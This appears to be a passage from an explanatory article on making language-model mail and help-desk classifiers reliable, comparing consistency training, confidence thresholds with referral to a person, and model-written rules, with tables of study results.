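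Hejabi's team measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings produce the same label. Across 11 sets of questions, training raised the agreement of a small Qwen model by an average of 11.6 percentage points and its F1 score by 8.9. For a small Llama model, the gains were 14.2 and 8.0. The fourth step seems to matter little, because the Qwen model gained 11.7 points of agreement and 8.4 of F1 without it.

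The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are four of the Qwen model's results:

| Task | Agreement before → after | F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one text follows from another | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| Choosing the right ending for a story | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| Whom or what a pronoun refers to | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

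On the last two tasks, the majority label was often wrong, so the model became slightly more consistent but slightly less accurate. An operator who measured only agreement would have concluded that the model improved on all four tasks. Rspamd's Bayes filter had a similar problem because it learned from GPT's labels, including the wrong ones.

The benefits mostly carried over to prompt wordings that the models hadn't seen in training, which matters for a filter because its operator will eventually rewrite the prompt. But both models had only about 3 billion parameters, and the study varied the wording of the prompt but not of the text being classified. The team also used correct labels to choose between trained versions of the model, so an operator would still need some correctly labelled mail. The method does not improve the models' explanations, which would need separate training of the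 kind that Zhao and Daumé tried.

### Sending doubtful messages to a person

If a filter has a probability for each label, the operator can let it act when the probability is high enough and send all other cases to a person.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that blocking a legitimate message costs 10, which is ten times as bad as delivering spam, as Graham estimated, and that having someone check a message costs 0.5 (an invented figure). For the invoice, with a spam probability of 75%, the expected costs are:

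- **Block it:** 0.25 × 10 = 2.5
- **Deliver it:** 0.75 × 1 = 0.75
- **Have someone check it:** 0.5

A person should check the invoice. With these costs, the filter should block a message only if its spam probability is at least 95%, and deliver it unchecked only if the probability is 50% or less.

Gupta tested this approach on a public collection of 47,837 help-desk requests. Sending a request to the right team cost nothing, having a person sort it cost 1, and sending it to the wrong team cost 5. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each word or pair of words. Gupta picked the threshold on one part of the collection and tested it on another:

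| Threshold | Sorted automatically | Correct among those | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| **0.60 (chosen)** | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The chosen threshold cut the share of requests sent to the wrong team from 15.3% to 3.5%, but left 29.5% of requests for people to sort. In theory, the classifier should act whenever its label has at least an 80% chance of being right, because the expected cost of a mistake is then no more than 1. The best threshold was lower because the classifier was underconfident. Judging from the table, requests with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 got the right label about 85% of the time, but those with scores between 0.50 and 0.60 only about 73% of the time.

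The best of the language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 47.7% accurate on 1,000 of the requests, compared with 87.9% for a trained DistilBERT. The comparison is unfair as a measure of ability because DistilBERT had learned from 33,486 labelled requests, while the language models saw only the categories' names and at most 24 examples.

The models' stated confidence is a bigger problem for this method. When given examples, GPT-4o mini reported 100% confidence for every request but was right 45.9% of the time, so no threshold can separate its correct labels from its wrong ones. Gupta used requests with known answers to convert each model's stated confidence into an estimated chance of being right, then applied the 80% rule. Seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every request to a person. The eighth, which used Haiku, sorted 19 of the 1,000 requests automatically, all correctly.

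Agreement between the language models was often a better guide. A correct label had a 59% to 77% chance of getting more agreement than a wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities of the label tokens might also be better, if the provider reveals them, but an operator would have to check their calibration on real mail in the same way.

*HyPAC* (2026) chooses the threshold using a sample with known labels. It calculates a cautious estimate of the error at every possible threshold, then picks the one that leaves the least work for people while keeping that estimate below a target. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) shows that a threshold chosen for several languages together lets through too many errors in the harder ones. Separate thresholds meet the target in every language, but people then have to check more of the mail in some languages than in others. The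 same could happen with different kinds of mail, such as newsletters and invoices.

In the language study, the error target limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all texts, including those that go to a person. If the target is 1% and people handle half of the mail, up to 2% of the automatic labels could be wrong.

Gupta also assumed that people always sort correctly, whereas the volunteers who labelled email for SpamOrHam had error rates of 5% to 7%. If a mail server sent 29.5% of its messages to staff, they would have to read 2,950 of every 10,000, including some private ones. Delivering doubtful messages with a warning and letting the recipient decide may be more practical. No threshold catches mistakes the model makes with high confidence, so nobody would check the invoice if the model gave it a spam probability of 99%.

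### Having the model write rules

None of these methods gives the customer a faithful reason, but using the language model before any mail arrives could. The model reads a collection of sorted messages and proposes rules. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each rule, and only that classifier labels new mail.

Suppose the model proposes two rules, and the classifier learns these weights (invented, like the threshold of 2.5 points for spam):

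| Rule | Points | Genuine invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject line is in capitals | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The link leads to a site other than the supplier's | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | **0.7 (ham)** | **3.7 (spam)** |

The calculation now includes the reason for blocking the forged invoice. Anyone can work out that the invoice would still score 3.0 with a lower-case subject line, so the link was enough to decide the label and the capitals were not. SpamAssassin's reports work the same way, except that here a language model would do the tedious work of thinking up rules.

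An ordinary program can check some rules, such as whether a subject line is in capitals. Other rules, such as whether a message "puts pressure on the reader", require a language model to judge each message, and its answer may vary or have a hidden cause. The points would still add up correctly, but the model's answer would be as hard to inspect as before.

Gupta's help-desk trial gives some idea of how much accuracy a simple classifier might lose. Logistic regression labelled 84.7% of the full test set correctly, compared with 87.7% for DistilBERT. The logistic regression classifier could use up to 100,000 words from the requests as features, rather than rules written by a model, so its reasons would be visible but long. A few dozen written rules would be easier to read but could well be less accurate.

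Putting the rules in a prompt instead doesn't have the same effect, because nobody can calculate in advance how a model will apply them. In the bug study, the most successful prompt left out an expert rule about faults in other packages. Removing that rule raised the F1 scores of all six models by 1.4 to 11.9 points.

Gupta and colleagues used the models' explanations as clues to recurring mistakes, not as the true reasons for the labels. In many explanations, the model identified a fault but dismissed it because the cause lay outside the package. The researchers therefore split the task into two questions, whether there was a bug and where it came from, and added a second model to check reports that the first had dismissed. The best accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.7%, or about five more reports labelled correctly out of 428. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they designed the change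 around errors on the same reports.

### Which failures each method addresses

An operator can combine several of these methods, for example by using repeatable kernels with a threshold. The table shows the effect of each one alone:

| Method | Random variation | Sensitivity to wording | Systematic error | Unfaithful reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over identical runs | Reduces it | Little effect | No help, and can make it worse | No effect |
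| Batch-invariant kernels | Remove it at temperature zero or with fixed random choices | No effect | No effect | No effect, but make them easier to test for |
| Constrained output | Removes variation in format only | Removes variation in format only | No effect, and can force a guess | No effect |
| Flip-Flop training | Not tested | Reduces it for prompts | Can reinforce it | No effect |
| Threshold and referral to a person | Catches some unstable labels | Catches some borderline messages | Misses confident errors | No effect, unless the person gives the reason |
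| Model-written rules in a simple classifier | Removes it if a program checks the rules | Removes it for prompts, but not for messages | Remains, but is easier to find and correct | Removes them if a program checks the rules |
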